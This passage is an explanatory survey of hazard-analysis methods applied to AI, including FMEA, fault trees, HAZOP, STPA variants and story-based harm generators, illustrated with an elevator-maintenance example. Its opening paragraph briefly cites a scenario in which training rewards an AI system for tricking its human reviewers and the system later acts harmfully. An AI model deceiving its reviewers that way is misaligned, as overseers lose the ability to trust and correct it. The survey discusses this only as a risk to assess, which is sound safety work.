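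Broad failure modes are also harder to score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an example in which training rewards an AI system for tricking its human reviewers, and the system later takes harmful actions. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero". One analyst might score that occurrence as a 1 and another as a 3, which would triple the RPN. The stranded employee's case is still worth recording, but the team should explain its reasoning beside the score and not expect another team to reach the same number.

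### Fault trees and HAZOP

A *fault tree* works backward from one bad event. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) traces the technique to Bell Laboratories in 1962 and says Boeing later developed it. The analyst might start with an employee being unable to reach her floor for more than a day, then ask what would have to happen first. An AND gate joins conditions that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives. Here, the accessible elevator must break down AND the software must rank it low AND the scheduler must leave the ranking alone. The low rank could come from a worn sensor OR stale training data OR a correct prediction of low usage. Analysts then look for the smallest sets of events that would cause the top event, a procedure that *PFL* (2023) describes. One such set is a breakdown, a correct prediction and an unchanged list, and preventing any of the three would block that route to the harm.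 If the events are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the set. Classical fault trees end in component failures, so the analyst must be willing to include a correct prediction among the causes. Each tree also covers only its top event, so a courier's injury on the stairs would need a separate tree.

*HAZOP* (hazard and operability analysis), which originated at the chemical company ICI in the early 1970s, looks for departures from what the designers intended. A team with varied expertise combines an item, one of its parameters and a guide word. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve with "too much" flow. For an elevator's repair priority, "more" would mean that a sound elevator moves up the list, and "less" that a failing one moves down. "Reverse" suggests a list with the healthiest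 elevators first, a mistake that none of the four FMEA rows covers. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can grow too quickly to manage, and teams may have to adapt the guide words to their field. HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design, according to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). The accessible elevator's low priority was intended, so applying guide words to that priority would again miss the stranded employee. Applying "more" to the time she waits for a repair would identify her problem, but only if the team had thought to include waiting time as a parameter.

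## What does systems-theoretic process analysis find?

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst studies who controls what in a system, what they know, and which of their decisions could lead to harm. The method suits cases in which no part is at fault, such as that of an employee who cannot reach her desk for two weeks because an accurate model gave the only accessible elevator a low priority.

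### Accidents in which every part works

Fault trees and FMEA treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, argued that this approach doesn't adequately account for software errors, complex human decisions and organisations. Her alternative is an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and STPA is the hazard analysis based on it. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. This can occur because a part breaks or because working parts interact badly.

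The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, as Leveson and Thomas describe it, is an example. The spacecraft's engines had to stop as soon as sensors on its legs signalled a landing. The sensors normally also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The software engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

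An event can count as a loss even if nobody is hurt. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as parked cars do on a ferry. The rental cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Testing the device by itself would have shown no fault.

Safety and reliability are therefore different properties. Slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, separate scenarios that are "unreliable but not unsafe" from those that are "unsafe but not unreliable". An elevator that often breaks down in a building with three others belongs to the first group. The stranded employee's case belongs to the second. An elevator does break down, but the maintenance system exists to handle breakdowns, and every part of that system does its job.

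STPA describes such cases with a control loop. A *controller*, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands (*control actions*) to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* from it. The controller chooses its commands by applying a rule to its current picture of the process, which engineers call its *process model*. Thomas (2024) draws the lander this way in *STPA Introduction*. The vibrating legs produced a landing signal in mid-air, so the computer's process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground. The computer then switched off the thrusters, following the correct rule of stopping the engines after landing. The slides in *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* describe an incorrect process model as a frequent source of accidents.

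Missing feedback can also cause problems. Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, though the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend adding the dip to the software rather than blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals.

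### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA has four steps, and analysts return to earlier ones as they learn more. In the first step, they list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A short list for the elevator system might look like this:

- **L-1:** Someone is injured.
- **L-2:** Someone loses access to a place they need to reach.
- **L-3:** The company loses tenants.
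- **H-1:** A floor in use has no working elevator for more than a day (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- **H-2:** An elevator carries passengers while worn beyond its safety limits (L-1, L-3).

The first hazard includes L-1 because a courier may get hurt carrying parcels up the stairs.

Analysts then turn each hazard into a *constraint*, a condition that the system has to satisfy. For H-1, every floor in use must have a working elevator again within a day. If that constraint is violated, a second one requires someone to find out that the day has passed and arrange another way for the people affected to work. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage. The company might hire more technicians, change the ranking or install a second elevator, and choosing too early could lead analysts to overlook a better option.

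The FMEA included the stranded employee only after someone wrote a requirement that described her problem almost exactly. STPA needs less foresight, because the team still has to list "someone loses access" as a loss but doesn't have to specify who loses it or how.

### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, placing the controllers with the most authority at the top. The table below gives the same information for the elevators, with a few details filled in.

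| Controller | Decision | Who or what it directs | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | How many technicians to employ; what the software should aim for | Scheduler and software | Monthly number of breakdowns |
| Software | Order of the repair list | Scheduler | Trips, door openings and hours in motion |
| Scheduler | "Schedule repair" | Technicians | The ranked list and reports of completed jobs |
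| Technicians | How to carry out the repair | Elevators | Condition of the elevator |
| Front-desk staff | None | Nobody | Riders' reports of broken elevators |

In the last row, the front-desk staff know which elevators are out of service and who is complaining, but they have no part in scheduling repairs. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing a control structure can make this kind of flaw obvious, and one of their examples is feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. The managers' row has a less obvious gap, because a monthly count of breakdowns does not show how long anyone waited for a repair.

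A control structure shows which commands and reports are possible, not whether anyone obeys the commands or sends the reports. For instance, the scheduler can change the order of the list but may never do so on a busy morning. Analysts deal with such possibilities in the next two steps.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts look for conditions under which each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four standard types of *unsafe control action*: a controller can fail to give a command, give one that causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies them to "schedule repair".

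| Type | What the scheduler does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Schedules no repair when a floor's only elevator has broken down | H-1 |
| Given | Schedules a two-day overhaul of a floor's only working elevator during the working week | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | Schedules the repair of a floor's only elevator after jobs in buildings with other elevators running | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | Calls the technician away halfway through repairing a worn elevator that then goes back into service | H-2 |

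Most of these decisions would be harmless elsewhere; postponing a repair is sensible in a building with four elevators. A full entry therefore includes the context, along with the controller, the control action, the way it goes wrong and the hazard. The context makes a vague warning about late repairs specific enough to check, because a company can look up which floors have only one elevator.

The second row shows that a well-meant overhaul can also strand the employee. This is easy to overlook because a team worried about neglected elevators will naturally look for repairs that never happen.

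### Loss scenarios and requirements

The fourth step explains why a controller might take an unsafe action. For the first row of the table, one *loss scenario* runs as follows:

1. A building's only accessible elevator breaks down. It made few trips before, and now it makes none.
2. The software treats low usage as low need and puts the repair near the bottom of the list.
3. The employee who depends on the elevator complains to the front desk every morning. The complaints never reach the software or the scheduler.
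4. The scheduler sees a low rank and no complaints, concludes that the repair can wait, and sends the technicians elsewhere.
5. The next day the elevator again logs no trips, so nothing moves it up the list.

The scenario shows why the problem doesn't correct itself. This elevator had only a short record of trips when it broke down, and its record now shows zero trips while it is out of service, whereas a busy elevator would have a long record of trips from before its breakdown. The fault tree included the correct prediction of low usage as one event among several. The control loop shows that the breakdown affects later predictions, and that the only information that could interrupt the cycle goes to people who cannot use it.

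Three requirements follow from the scenario. A report of a broken elevator must reach the scheduler within an hour, with information on whether another elevator serves the same floors. If none does, the scheduler must send a technician that day, whatever the elevator's rank. The software must not lower an elevator's priority because of trips it missed while out of service. The company can meet the first requirement with a shared database or a telephone. The analysis also records the purpose of each requirement, so a manager who wants to drop the telephone call can trace it back to H-1 and see which loss it helps prevent.

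Analysts also look for scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but nobody carries it out. Suppose the scheduler sends a technician at once, but the technician lacks a part and marks the visit as complete. The job disappears from the list, though the elevator is still broken. A suitable requirement would be that the job stays open until the elevator is running again.

This step relies heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

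### PHASE: adapting the method for AI

Most guidance on STPA is about systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, for which people largely agree on what counts as an accident. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how well the four steps work for AI by applying them to three systems. The first uses linear regression to warn Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second is being developed in Canada to set insulin doses using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The third is a text-to-image model that artists use for storyboards. They turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety.

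They found that the steps needed few changes. The largest was in the choice of losses. Only two of the 14 losses they listed involve death or injury. The others include a baby's medical privacy, a diabetic patient's comfort and autonomy, and the diversity of an artist's images. To find such losses, the researchers recommend consulting published harm taxonomies, regulations and affected communities. A broad list of harms can therefore be the starting point for an STPA.

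PHASE also includes the people who build the system in the control structure. The researchers drew three diagrams for each of the three cases, and some cover data collection or model development. In those diagrams, a data team may be the controller of a dataset. The researchers found it hard to draw a useful boundary around the model alone, because developers choose its data and architecture but do not control what it learns.

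The model's place in the diagram depends on the rules for using it. The sepsis alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but the software controls the doctors if the hospital requires them to act on the alarm. The elevator software's role could change in the same way, even with no change to the code. Its list is advice while the scheduler can reorder it, but would become a command if managers began to question every departure from the ranking.

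Some of the unsafe control actions in the case studies were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others were poor decisions by developers or users. For example, the data team in the sepsis project might train the model on clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, although the model is meant to warn of sepsis before anyone suspects it. Others were failures of communication, such as model developers receiving the wrong safety requirements or having no time to meet them before launch.

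Missing feedback between teams was a common explanation. Model developers often work with datasets that another group assembled earlier, and have no way to tell that group about problems. The storyboard analysis also found that the analyst responsible for safety requirements got no feedback from the data scientists who had to apply them. The researchers suggest that a company could require approval of data quality in response.

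Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts examine the whole system, include social causes and social harms, trace each harm to someone able to prevent it, and keep track of new hazards as the system changes. The case studies partly support the first three claims, since they contain diagrams, losses and scenarios of the kind described. The fourth rests more on argument. The insulin model would keep adapting to its patient, and an analyst could update the diagram to match, but the paper reports no analysis repeated after such a change. The researchers also judged the benefits by reflecting on their own work, and only four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline.

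### Prescription scores and facial recognition

The PHASE studies show that analysts can include social harms in an STPA. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested, in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, whether the method helps to find such harms. They had no direct access to the data or working versions of the two systems they studied, so they relied on manuals, patents, legal documents and published research.

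The first case was a score that predicts whether a patient will misuse prescription drugs. The researchers found that 27 US jurisdictions (out of 50 states and the District of Columbia) used machine learning for such scores, which doctors and pharmacists consult when they write or fill certain prescriptions. The team listed over thirty possible losses and condensed them into five groups:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
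- unequal treatment of social groups
- damage to a patient's reputation, work, family or privacy
- worse healthcare, including abandonment by doctors
- pressure towards crime or unsafe treatment

The last group shows what the control loops contributed. The system also adds up the scores of each doctor's patients, which encourages doctors to avoid patients with high scores. A doctor may drop such a patient to protect their own rating, and a pharmacist may refuse to serve them, which the system also encourages. Still in pain, the patient may buy drugs illegally, without medical supervision or protection against an overdose.

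The analysis also pointed out that states wanted to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the model's score targeted drug diversion, meaning illegal distribution or use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Nationally, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while the rate of overdose deaths rose. These trends may have separate causes, so they don't prove that the programmes did harm, but they show that success on the model's target can coincide with failure on the states' goal.

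Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that others had already discovered this mismatch, but say that the discovery took substantial research, whereas the first steps of STPA were enough to find it. That comparison is generous to STPA, because the team drew on published studies of these scores and might not have noticed the mismatch without them.

The error rates also came from those studies, not from STPA. In a reconstruction of such a score, 89% of the patients in the top 1% were false alarms, and that group included only 37% of the patients the score was meant to find. STPA linked these errors to patient harm, since a false alarm is one way for a patient to end up without treatment.

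The second case was facial recognition in criminal investigations. The team separated losses to individuals from losses to society. Individuals could suffer losses such as missing a job or a college place after a wrongful arrest. Losses to society included wrongful convictions, fewer opportunities for a demographic group, and a real or perceived surveillance state. The team identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions.

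Most of the analysis concerned the developers, whose decisions the team treated as control actions. One such action is to "define social and ethical success metrics". If the developers omit it, they may never measure the harm of a false accusation. Investigators may then place too much confidence in a match, and the police may obtain a warrant for someone who merely resembles the person in a photograph. A witness who mistakenly confirms the match would make matters worse. The team also considered scale, since a system with 99.9% accuracy, applied once to each of New York City's 5.4 million adults, would misidentify about 5,400 of them.

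The team had to adjust the standard types of unsafe action. A decision about training data has no obvious duration, so they replaced "stopped too soon or continued too long" with "too little or too much". Some of the resulting entries are not very informative. In one, failing to select data carefully is listed as hazardous, but selecting it can also be hazardous because useful data may be lost, and the selection can be too strict or too loose. This identifies a trade-off without showing a developer how to make it.

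### RL-STPA: testing a learned policy

Analysts of the facial recognition system could discuss the developers' decisions because people make them one at a time. A program trained by reinforcement learning has a *policy*, a learned rule that turns each observation directly into an action. When the policy is a neural network, nobody can identify separate control actions or the reasons for them by inspecting it. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces much of the reasoning about diagrams with experiments.

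Their example was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The first step, identifying losses and hazards, stayed the same. The losses included injury, property damage and a failed delivery, and one hazard was flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle. The researchers then divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, instead of drawing the policy's internal controls. They trained the drone on the whole mission but tested it on separate parts, and reported results for obstacle avoidance.

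They then changed the conditions and looked for the four types of unsafe action in the drone's flight paths. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, avoid one that isn't there, react too late, or react with too little force. The researchers classified the last type as a problem of duration, although it again concerns amount.

| Wind speed | Successful flights past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
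| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

A cluster of three trees also reduced the success rate to 90% in tests without wind. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to the drone reacting too strongly or too weakly. They concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, among obstacles like those in its training. To prepare it for wider use, they added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not report whether the retrained drone performed better.

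The conclusion about safe winds is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. Even in still air, the drone passed the tree but came closer than the permitted 0.25 metres. Under STPA, that is a hazard even if no crash follows, because a gust at the wrong moment could cause one. The test was also small. The 55% success rate in medium wind represents 11 of 20 flights.

A general test of the drone in wind would have produced the same success rates. STPA added a link from each failed flight to a type of unsafe action, a hazard and a change in training. It could not fully explain the failures, because the researchers can match wind conditions to the network's bad reactions but cannot say why it reacts that way. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their tests may miss rare cases and that real flights may differ from simulated ones.

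### Where the boundary lies

An STPA covers only what the analyst puts in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and suggest drawing its boundary around everything the designers have some control over. For the elevators, the boundary depends on whose designers are meant. The software's vendor might include only the usage logs, the model and the list, and leave out the front desk and the complaints. The property company would include both, and also the number of technicians. A city official could add the building code that permits a single accessible elevator.

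Users of the method agree that this matters. Hong and colleagues regard predefined boundaries as a limit of traditional hazard analysis. They looked beyond those boundaries for hazards in their hiking app, which is one reason their list grew so long. Jatho and colleagues think that STPA depends far more than conventional methods do on the experts who take part. Their first team included a sociologist, whose contribution was valuable in both case studies. Rismani and colleagues want industry standards for a good analysis, because the analysts' values affect the result and a poor analysis could give false reassurance.

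Proponents reply that the first diagram doesn't have to be complete. In the handbook's procedure, analysts give each controller responsibilities, then work out what information it needs to fulfil them and where that information could come from. If the scheduler is responsible for keeping every floor accessible, it needs information about which floors have lost their elevator. Even the vendor's analysts might then identify the front desk as a source. But they would first have to give the scheduler that responsibility, and a vendor who thinks the scheduler's job is to work through a list might not.

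Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them.

### Time and probabilities

STPA is also slow. Hong and colleagues call it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and consider the traditional version unsuitable for fast software development, so they used a language model for parts of it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that PHASE takes time and expertise, and that companies unwilling to commit either will not adopt it. Analysing a large system can take a great deal of work. For a 2023 study of laboratory data in US healthcare, which MIT lists among STPA publications, researchers interviewed fifty people and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios.

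The method's developers disagree that it is expensive. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods in comparisons, and *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) puts the saving at "orders of magnitude". The developers also recommend starting before the detailed design exists, when a brief analysis can prevent expensive changes later. Both sides may be right, because they compare STPA with different alternatives. An aircraft manufacturer has to analyse hazards anyway, so a cheaper method saves it money, whereas a team building a hiking app would probably have done no hazard analysis, so any method adds to its costs.

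*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that outside specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied the method to real systems and identified both benefits and limitations. Thomas, the report's first author, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Critics also complain that STPA gives no probabilities, so a manager with a hundred scenarios cannot tell which are likely. Proponents answer that software and people do not fail at stable rates. They suggest ranking the scenarios by the losses they lead to, which is possible because every scenario traces back to a loss.

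That ranking works when the losses differ. In the elevator example, three of the four unsafe actions lead to H-1 and therefore to the same losses, so the ranking cannot separate them. The company would still want to know whether its scheduler misses repairs every week or once in ten years. Researchers who apply STPA to AI have reintroduced frequencies for similar reasons. Jatho and colleagues conclude from the prescription score that analysts should consider how often a system enters a hazardous state, and Senczyszyn and colleagues try to estimate the likelihood of each loss scenario from test flights. Such estimates are reasonable when a system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and someone records the results, but they help little with a new system or a rare event.

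### Harms to society at large

A control loop needs somebody who can act and some way for them to learn the effects. The elevator company has both, or could easily get them, but both are often missing for harms to society. For example, loss of confidence in the justice system, one of the losses in the facial recognition study, builds up over many cases. According to Jatho and colleagues, more than 3,200 state and local agencies reported using the technology as of 2016, and their rules varied. No single agency controls public confidence, and an agency that makes a wrongful arrest may never learn how the arrest affected that confidence.

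Describing human relationships as commands and feedback also misrepresents some of them. Rismani and colleagues say this approach captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. If coworkers gradually persuade each other to trust a model, an analyst who draws arrows between them would imply an authority that none of them has.

Proponents reply by defining control very broadly. Leveson and Thomas include laws, courts, insurance, workplace culture and self-interest, so a regulator can appear in the diagram above a company. Analysts have used STPA this way in healthcare. The laboratory data study found that the way US agencies shared oversight left gaps and made responsibility unclear. A 2025 report on health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, also in MIT's list, found recurring weaknesses, including unused or delayed feedback and clinical rules that nobody was responsible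 for.

These studies are fair evidence that the method can be applied beyond a single company, but they concern fields that already have regulators, records and a definition of acceptable care. For a harm such as political polarisation, an analyst could draw an empty box where a controller should be, and finding that nobody is responsible would be a useful result. The fourth step would be difficult, though, because the analyst must explain how one system's decisions lead to the loss, and many companies, politicians and users contribute to polarisation at the same time.

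## How is a long list of harms cut to a few severe scenarios?

A finished harm matrix or STPA can contain hundreds of entries, more than most developers will read. Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach the people least likely to try, *non-champions*, their term for people with no formal role in responsible AI and no prior interest in it. Their generator shows each non-champion two short stories about their own system. It begins by filling in a matrix, much as *AHA!* does, but unlike the exhaustive tools, it discards most of the stories before anyone reads them.

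### The elevator story

The paper opens with a story about David, the only employee who uses his building's accessible elevator. As in the earlier examples, the maintenance software gives the elevator low priority because few people use it, and David's complaints change nothing. The elevator breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting, trapping him for hours while important guests tour the building. His account goes viral, and an investigation under US disability law follows. The same software turns out to have given accessible elevators low priority in dozens of buildings, and the company faces millions of dollars in fines, settlements and repairs.

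The matching cell in the earlier elevator matrix gave only the outcome, a stranded employee who loses pay. The story adds a cause that an engineer at the company can check by looking up how the model ranks rarely used elevators. It also includes a warning that nobody acted on and shows that one design decision can affect many buildings at once.

The story is a less thorough analysis than the STPA scenario. It doesn't explain who received David's complaints or why that person could not change the schedule. The shareholder meeting makes the breakdown memorable but has nothing to do with the software. Much of the ending is about the company's bills and bad publicity, which may well persuade a manager but gives engineers little help in deciding what to fix.

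### Why the stories have five qualities

Nahar and colleagues started from a theory of adult learning in which people change deeply held beliefs after a "disorienting dilemma", an experience that conflicts with their assumptions. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people find such conflicts uncomfortable and try to resolve them. Neither theory covers how to write a story that has this effect, so the researchers derived five qualities from *Made to Stick*.

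A story should be surprising because people notice unexpected things and think about them more deeply. It should be concrete because, according to dual-coding theory, people store concrete information as both words and images, which makes it easier to recall. It should be severe because people judge risks partly by how strongly they feel about the outcome. It should be relevant because readers are more likely to think through a relevant message. The data scientists the researchers had observed earlier dismissed familiar news stories about biased algorithms as unrelated to their projects. The set of stories should be diverse so that it presents several points of view, which research on narrative associates with greater engagement, and helps readers anticipate more than one kind of harm.

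These are mostly reasons why a reader would pay attention. The list omits plausibility, which matters because strong feelings about an outcome can make a remote risk seem more urgent than a common one. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), an earlier study of scenarios written by a language model, human raters scored plausibility as well as severity, magnitude and how specifically a harm affected vulnerable groups.

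### From a matrix to two stories

The user enters a description of the system, its purpose and a typical use. The generator then follows eight steps, shown here with illustrative details for the elevators:

1. Start from a fixed list of harm types, taken from published taxonomies and Microsoft's fairness goals. The list includes unequal access to opportunities, reinforcement of biases, cultural misrepresentation and erasure of minorities.
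2. Ask a language model for direct and indirect stakeholders, both obvious and surprising. The scheduler and the office workers are obvious. A surprising one might be a physiotherapist on the fourth floor whose patients cannot climb the stairs.
3. Add possible demographic details for each stakeholder, such as age, gender and ethnicity.
4. Write a story for each combination of harm type and stakeholder. Five harm types and twelve stakeholders would give 60 stories.
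5. Write the stories again, giving the model its earlier attempts as examples of what to avoid, so that the new ones are less predictable.
6. Sort the stories into ten clusters by content, and take a sample from the five smallest.
7. Have one model make the sampled stories more concrete and severe while a second model checks them, with up to three revisions.
8. Ask a language model to choose the two stories with the greatest magnitude and scope of harm that also have the other qualities.

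The tool shows the stories inside a copy of Microsoft's impact assessment form when the user reaches the fairness questions and asks for help. The user can request up to three more stories, give feedback or have the tool generate new ones. Generation typically takes three to four minutes, so the tool often starts while the user fills in earlier screens.

### How clustering favours unusual harms

In the sixth step, the software turns each story into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. An algorithm called K-means then divides the stories into *k* groups. It assigns each story to the nearest of *k* central points, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Nahar and colleagues set *k* to 10.

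Suppose the 60 elevator stories form clusters of 14, 11, 9, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The five smallest contain 12 stories, so the other 48 cannot be selected. Whatever the cluster sizes, the five smallest of ten clusters hold at most half of the stories.

The software makes this cut before it ranks anything by severity. The final two stories are therefore the most severe of the unusual ones, and the software may already have dropped a worse harm from a crowded cluster. The researchers made the cut because, when they used single prompts, the language model kept returning to the same themes, especially race and gender, which their readers had learned to ignore.

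But a cluster can also be large because a harm affects many kinds of people. A broken elevator can strand an employee in a wheelchair, a visitor on crutches, a parent with a pushchair and the physiotherapist's patients. Their stories would be similar and could easily form the largest cluster. If they did, the generator would discard the loss of access, the central harm in David's story. Rewriting for surprise might spread these stories across several clusters, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Cluster size reflects how often the model wrote about a theme, which is a poor guide to how often the harm occurs.

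Some of the severity also comes from editing. In the seventh step, a model rewrites the stories to make them more severe, and the eighth step compares the rewritten versions. The model could turn a parcel delay that was only a nuisance into a missed delivery of urgent medicine. The final ranking therefore depends partly on how far the model could escalate each story, and a reader cannot tell how serious the original harm was.

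### The test against plainer stories

Nahar and colleagues tested the generator on 15 applications sampled from the internet, including voice assistants, image search and demand forecasting. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o a single prompt asking for scenarios of about the same length, 175 words, in which relevant stakeholders are harmed. GPT-4o then rated each story yes or no on severity, surprise, concreteness and relevance. The researchers measured diversity by the average distance between the embeddings of the stories' titles, with a larger distance meaning that the titles differ more.

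| Measure | Sticky stories | Single-prompt stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 99.2% | 68.3% | +30.9 percentage points |
| Surprising | 78.3% | 35.4% | +42.9 percentage points |
| Concrete | 100% | 1.7% | +98.3 percentage points |
| Relevant | 89.2% | 97.9% | −8.7 percentage points |
| Diversity of titles | 0.156 | 0.098 | +0.058 |
| Tokens (pieces of text processed) | 56,665 | 1,232 | 46 times as many |
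| Time | 50 seconds | 9 seconds | About 5.5 times as long |

The gap in concreteness is the largest in the table but perhaps the least informative. The generator revises its stories to make them more concrete, while the single prompt, as the researchers describe it, only asked for harm scenarios of a certain length. A single prompt that spelled out all five qualities would have been a harder test. The comparison also covers the generator as a whole, so it doesn't show which steps are worth including. The researchers credit the clustering for the greater diversity, but the surprising stakeholders and the rewriting could also have produced it.

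GPT-4o both wrote and rated the stories, so the researchers checked its ratings. Three of them used 20 stories to agree on definitions, and one then rated 30 more to compare with the model's ratings. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1.00 for concreteness, 0.94 for surprise and 0.84 for relevance, but only 0.48 for severity. In every disagreement about severity, the model had rated a single-prompt story severe and the researcher had not. The 68.3% figure for single-prompt stories is therefore probably too high, which would make the real gap in severity wider than 30.9 points.

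The paper reports 120 stories for each method, but fifteen applications, two fairness goals and two stories per goal make only 60. The percentages for the sticky stories fit a total of 120, with 119 severe, 94 surprising and 107 relevant, and could not all have come from 60. Perhaps the researchers ran the generator twice for each goal. But two of the percentages for the single-prompt stories, 35.4% and 97.9%, don't correspond to a whole number of stories out of either 60 or 120. The gaps in surprise and concreteness are too large for a counting problem to reverse. The smaller gap in relevance is less certain, especially as all the stories are about the same 15 applications.

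### What the developer never sees

Frequent harms of moderate severity are the most likely to be cut. Suppose the elevator software sends technicians to inspect working elevators, and 400 people each wait two extra minutes a day as a result. Together they lose more than 13 hours daily, but each person's delay is less striking than a man trapped for hours. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of the risks of language models, describes the same tension between a single piece of fatal medical advice and the many students who learn less because a chatbot does their homework. Rare, sensational harms already tend to crowd out widespread, mundane ones in public discussion. The review recommends measuring both individual incidents and effects across a population, but two severe scenarios can help only with individual incidents.

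In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Nahar and colleagues accept that extreme stories could obscure subtle, cumulative and structural harms. They also expect practitioners who see such stories regularly to grow numb to them. They think a dramatic story should ideally come first and lead to a calmer, more detailed analysis with other tools.

The fairness goals exclude other harms before any stories are written. The elevator controllers' logs could reveal when a small office is empty, which is a privacy and security problem, and a worn elevator could injure a passenger of any background. Neither harm fits naturally under a list of fairness-related harm types. This is awkward because Nahar and colleagues had criticised practitioners for treating responsible AI as a matter of race and gender and overlooking privacy and safety. A team could add other harm types to the first step, but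 the researchers have not tested the generator that way. The fairness goals also differed between their tests. The offline evaluation used quality of service and allocation of resources, whereas the study with 29 practitioners replaced quality of service with stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs.

A company could recover some of the lost coverage with little extra work by saving the discarded stories for the assessment's reviewer. The developer would still read two stories, and the reviewer could check whether the crowded clusters contain something more important. But the researchers rated only finished stories, so their results don't show how many harms worth considering the generator dropped.

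### Other ways to choose

A team can shorten a list without discarding whole themes by merging similar hazards under broader descriptions, as Hong and colleagues did. The many stories about people stranded by a broken elevator would then become one entry, whereas the sticky-story generator might drop them all. However, the merged entry would be less vivid, and the list would still be too long for someone who doesn't want to read a list.

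*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from common scenarios instead of unusual ones. Its example is the economic damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, which involve too many combinations of attackers, targets and methods to model them all. The researchers keep scenarios that are plausible and that past data show to be prevalent, then add a few novel elements for diversity. They also consider which AI capabilities would affect the risk most, and have cyber experts check the selection. This is a sensible way to estimate expected damage, and it works best in fields with good records. There are probably few records of maintenance software stranding people, so a company that relied on them might conclude that the problem was rare even though nobody had been counting cases.

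Real incidents can also replace invented stories. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by how well they fit a new product, using explicit technical, operational and user-facing attributes instead of the textual similarity that *Farsight* relies on. For the elevators, a search by attributes might find a case where other software gave poorer service to people who used it less, even if the report never mentioned elevators. Developers cannot easily dismiss a real incident as far-fetched. However, the tool can draw only on harms that have already happened to someone and been reported.

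*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses incident data to prioritize categories of harm. It ranks harms by severity, without requiring a precise number for each, and measures how unevenly they are distributed. In its data, political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the researchers recommend addressing them first. Such a ranking could help a regulator decide which categories to examine first, but an elevator company would still need a scenario about its own software.

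*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses short stories but doesn't select them for severity. The researchers began with 38 ideas for consumer health products and had a language model write use cases for each, including a possible benefit, a possible harm and a way the product could fail. The model then played the people involved while a simulated environment responded to their actions, and it condensed the log into a five-sentence story. The researchers judged the stories partly on whether they showed realistic AI behaviour with meaningful social consequences.

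They also tested parts of their method separately, which Nahar and colleagues did not. When the language model Gemma wrote the stories, GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the full method's stories over a standard set in 91% of comparisons, averaged over five criteria. That figure fell to 73% without the simulated environment and to 85% without the role-playing. So for this method, simulating the consequences of each action seems to matter more than giving the characters separate voices.

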